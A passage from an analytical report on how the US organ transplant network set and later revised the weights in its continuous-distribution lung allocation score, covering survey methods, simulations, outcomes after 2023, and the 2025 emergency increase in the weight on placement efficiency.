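| Urgency on the waiting list | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Biology that makes matching harder | 5% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Having been a living donor | – | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Proximity or placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

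The committee's published weights add up to only 91%. Its weight on biology was probably 19%, because that fits both the published ranking of the criteria and Alcorn's statement that the committee gave 54% of the weight to equity.

The rows are not fully comparable either. In the first column, biology covers only whether the donor's blood type is identical to the candidate's or merely compatible, while in the surveys it also covers antibodies and height. The 4% for age is based on lungs from adult donors, where the old rules put adults ahead of children, but the 22% and 26% favour children.

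Proximity's weight fell from 81% to 10%, but the survey stated no range for distance, so we cannot tell how much of the change reflects different values from those behind the old policy. The committee was building the scales that convert distance into points at the same time, and those scales determined how much a 10% weight would matter in practice.

The survival question asked about living for at least one year after a transplant, but the new score uses expected survival over five years. Some respondents objected that one year was too short, and one said their answer would differ for longer-term outcomes. The answers are therefore weak evidence about how much five-year survival should count.

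The averages also hid disagreements between groups. When people weighed urgency against survival after transplant, the general public gave urgency 36% and survival 64%, almost the reverse of the old score, while hospital professionals gave urgency 56%. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, put more weight on placement efficiency than any other group. The community column counts six groups equally, so these staff contributed a sixth of it, although they would have to place lungs over longer distances. The OPTN could have asked them what problems they expected.

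### How simulation changed the weights

The committee then asked for simulations of six possible scores. Valapour and colleagues fixed biology at 15%, priority for children at 20% and priority for living donors at 5%. They varied the weight on placement efficiency and the ratio of urgency to survival after transplant, and ran each version ten times on candidates from 2018 and 2019. The table shows the averages.

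| Urgency : survival | Placement efficiency | Waiting-list deaths in two years | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | – | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 1:1 | 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| 1:1 | 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| 1:1 | 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| 2:1 | 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |
| 2:1 | 15% | 236 | 24.1% | 288 |
| 2:1 | 20% | 247 | 23.9% | 245 |

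The committee chose the 1:1 ratio with 10% for placement efficiency. Its AHP answers had implied a ratio of 2.7:1, so the final score is closer to the community's answers, which implied a ratio close to 1:1. Valapour and colleagues attribute the choice to the simulations, in which the 1:1 ratio gave more transplants to people with the best long-term prospects.

That choice still involved a value judgment. With the same weight on efficiency, the 2:1 ratio had 29 fewer waiting-list deaths than 1:1 and about the same share of recipients who died within two years. The case for 1:1 therefore depends on benefits after the second year, which the researchers didn't have enough follow-up data to simulate.

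*Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design* (Weimer, 2025) describes a similar shift across the OPTN's plans for several organs. Weights began as statements of values and became settings that designers adjusted to improve predicted outcomes. Zilberstein and colleagues also focus on outcomes, recommending that people be asked about them when setting weights for hearts. The OPTN had asked the public about criteria instead, so respondents never chose between, for example, 29 deaths on the waiting list and longer survival for other patients.

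### Results after March 2023

Early results on the main aim were good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of national and multicentre studies, finds that transplant rates rose and waiting-list mortality fell, while short-term survival after transplant did not fall. Access appears to have improved for women, short candidates and some patients with antibodies that make matching difficult. Donated lungs also travelled further to reach recipients.

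One of the larger studies, by Mary Raddawi and colleagues at Columbia University, covered 24,368 patients listed since 2015. Danford (2025), in *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system*, reports that a smaller proportion died or left the list after the change, including among the most urgent patients. Before-and-after comparisons like this can't show that the score caused the whole improvement, because the supply of donor lungs and the technology for preserving them were also changing.

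The simulation predicted some of these changes better than others.

| Outcome | Simulated change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list deaths | Down 40% | Mortality fell |
| Median travel distance | Up from 195 to 353 nautical miles | Distance rose |
| Transplants per patient-year | Down from 1.77 to 1.60 | Rate rose |
| Transplants per patient-year, blood type O | Up from 1.54 to at least 1.84 | Rate fell at first |

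The forecast for the overall transplant rate may have failed because the simulation used donors from 2018 and 2019. The error about blood type O was more serious. People with type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. The old rules partly protected type O patients by putting candidates with the donor's blood type first. The new score replaced that priority with points for blood type.

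Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, writes that transplant rates for type O candidates fell soon after the launch, and blames the loss of the old priority, whose importance the simulation had underestimated. Sinha adds that their transplant rate improved after the OPTN raised their points for blood type to 5 in September 2023. The 2026 review still lists them among the groups at a disadvantage.

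The survey didn't cause this problem, because respondents weighed biology as a whole and specialists designed the scale that turned each blood type into points. Different survey answers about the importance of biology would not have revealed that type O candidates were getting too few points for blood type, but a more accurate simulation might have.

### Lungs offered out of sequence

Procurement organisations are supposed to offer lungs in the order of the match run. Offering or giving an organ to someone outside that order is called allocation out of sequence. In October 2025, HRSA linked a rise in this practice to the 2023 score, based on preliminary analyses.

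The score could have contributed, because when distance counts for less, hospitals from a wider area appear near the top of the list, and staff may have to contact more of them before one accepts. At its 13 November meeting, the lung committee treated the number of transplant programmes at the top of the match as a sign of this difficulty (OPTN, 2025). The 2020 survey had no separate criterion for the difficulty. People compared transport costs with other inefficiencies related to distance, so their answers can't show how much having to contact many hospitals should count.

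But the timing suggests that the weight on efficiency wasn't the only cause. By November 2025, out-of-sequence allocation had fallen for all organs and was approaching its earlier level for lungs, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of that month's Board meeting. Placement efficiency still had a weight of 10%. Lungs were the first organ to move to continuous distribution, so a fall across all organs suggests a more general cause, such as closer scrutiny. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last after the scrutiny ended. If not, the OPTN would still have an enforcement problem, which new weights could ease but not solve.

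### The vote for 15%

In mid-October 2025, the lung committee was planning a different change, which was to put more weight on blood type. Its modelling suggested that this would reduce disparities while total waiting-list deaths and median travel distance stayed stable, according to the summary of its 14 October meeting (OPTN, 2025). The Board wanted proposals to reduce out-of-sequence allocation, so by 30 October the committee was reviewing simulations of a higher weight on placement efficiency (OPTN, 2025).

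The committee recommended more modelling, a strategy for all organs, faster introduction of changes it had already approved, and a short trial of extra efficiency points. The Board asked for a policy proposal in time for its meeting on 20 November.

The committee had time to test only a few weights and three scales for turning distance into points. Waiting-list mortality rose when the weight on placement efficiency went above 15%. At 15%, one of the new scales cut travel distance and the number of hospitals near the top of the list. It also avoided most of the harm to children and type O candidates, but short candidates remained vulnerable.

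All committee members were uncomfortable with changing the score while compliance was improving. But they voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that 15% with this scale was the most responsible option if the Board insisted on acting immediately. The Board then voted 30 to 2 to approve an increase to 15% as an emergency measure.

The increase in placement efficiency's weight from 10% to 15% came from a judgment about logistics and compliance, and the Board did not ask people for new weights. The community survey had given placement efficiency 10%, and the committee's AHP exercise had given it 9%. To keep the total at 100%, the OPTN multiplied every other weight by 85/90. Urgency and survival each fell from 25% to 23.6%, biology from 15% to 14.2%, priority for children from 20% to 18.9%, and priority for living donors from 5% to 4.7%.

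The exchange rates changed much more than the size of these reductions suggests. A full swing in placement efficiency is now worth 64% of a full swing in urgency, up from 40%. The effect on a particular pair of candidates also depends on the new distance scale, which replaced separate scales for travel costs and other inefficiencies. Type O candidates lost some of the points that the 2023 correction had given them, although the committee had been planning to increase their priority.

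Earlier simulations by Valapour and colleagues roughly indicate the trade-off the Board was making. Raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% with a 1:1 ratio cut the median distance by 70 miles and added nine waiting-list deaths over two years. The size of that increase is uncertain, because deaths ranged from 251 to 270 across the ten runs at 10% and from 253 to 284 at 15%. The simulations also used the old distance scales and took the extra five percentage points only from urgency and survival.

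### Objections and the decision still to come

In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote to HRSA and the OPTN. They said that the Board had overridden its experts' unanimous opposition, that patients had no say before the vote, and that out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself. They also feared more deaths among the candidates who are hardest to match. The Board's record supports much of this but also shows that the committee had endorsed 15% as a fallback.

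The new weights took effect in May 2026, more than five months after the emergency vote. Sinha argues that this delay shows there was no emergency. The OPTN accepted public comments until 3 July, as HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) announced.

Some commenters questioned whether a national weight was the right tool. The surgical and medical directors of Tampa General Hospital's lung programme pointed out that hospitals can already filter out offers that are too distant. They argued that a higher weight on efficiency penalises programmes willing to travel, and may hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who already lose points because their expected survival is shorter. Sinha suggested that if the OPTN kept the 15%, it should take the extra five points from the priority for children. That would protect type O candidates, but the 2020 respondents had ranked access for children as most important.

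The comments are a poor guide to how many people hold each view, because the Lung Transplant Foundation offered supporters a one-minute letter template and aimed for more than 500 submissions. Like the AHP survey, the consultation attracted people with a direct interest in the result. The comments were more useful for finding objections and alternatives than for estimating average preferences.

Outsiders also couldn't easily tell whether the change was working. At a Board meeting in June, a member asked for public dashboards showing out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, and HRSA staff replied that they were still building them (OPTN, 2026). The OPTN states in its proposal that the new weights won't eliminate out-of-sequence allocation. Even if it falls further, it will be difficult to credit the new weights, because it had already fallen under the old ones.

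HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) reported Board decisions on other subjects but none on the lung proposal. It said the Board would next meet in person on 28 and 29 September. The emergency resolution expires 12 months after its effective date unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. If that period began when the scores changed, it ends in May 2027.

### Kidneys and the pause for other organs

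The OPTN ran a similar AHP exercise for kidneys in early 2022, with 431 participants and eight criteria. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 65% of participants worked at transplant hospitals and only 10% were patients. The sample was larger than the lung survey's, but patients made up a much smaller share of it. The OPTN again calculated a second set of results in which each group counted equally, but this can't make a few patients representative of everyone waiting for a kidney.

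The questions were better because people compared descriptions of patients, such as someone who could no longer have dialysis and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years, rather than abstract criteria. Four days after the survey opened, the OPTN clarified the description of a "very nearby" candidate, telling participants to assume that the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. This gave them a range to consider, much as swing weighting does.

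Placement efficiency still came last, and medical urgency came first. The lung survey's vague wording may therefore not have been the main reason efficiency ranked low in that survey. However, kidneys tolerate long journeys better than lungs do, so people had less reason to worry about distance with kidneys.

One participant also objected to comparing a child with an adult who was expected to live a long time after a transplant, because a child would normally be expected to live longer. Someone who favoured the child might have been thinking of youth, survival or both. Another participant opposed priority for medical urgency because hospitals could easily game it. The weight on urgency doesn't distinguish this concern about enforcement from a view about how much urgency should matter.

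The kidney weights have not yet been used to allocate any organs. After reviewing out-of-sequence allocation in 2025, HRSA told the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution because of concerns about compliance. The pause was to last until the OPTN had corrected the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).
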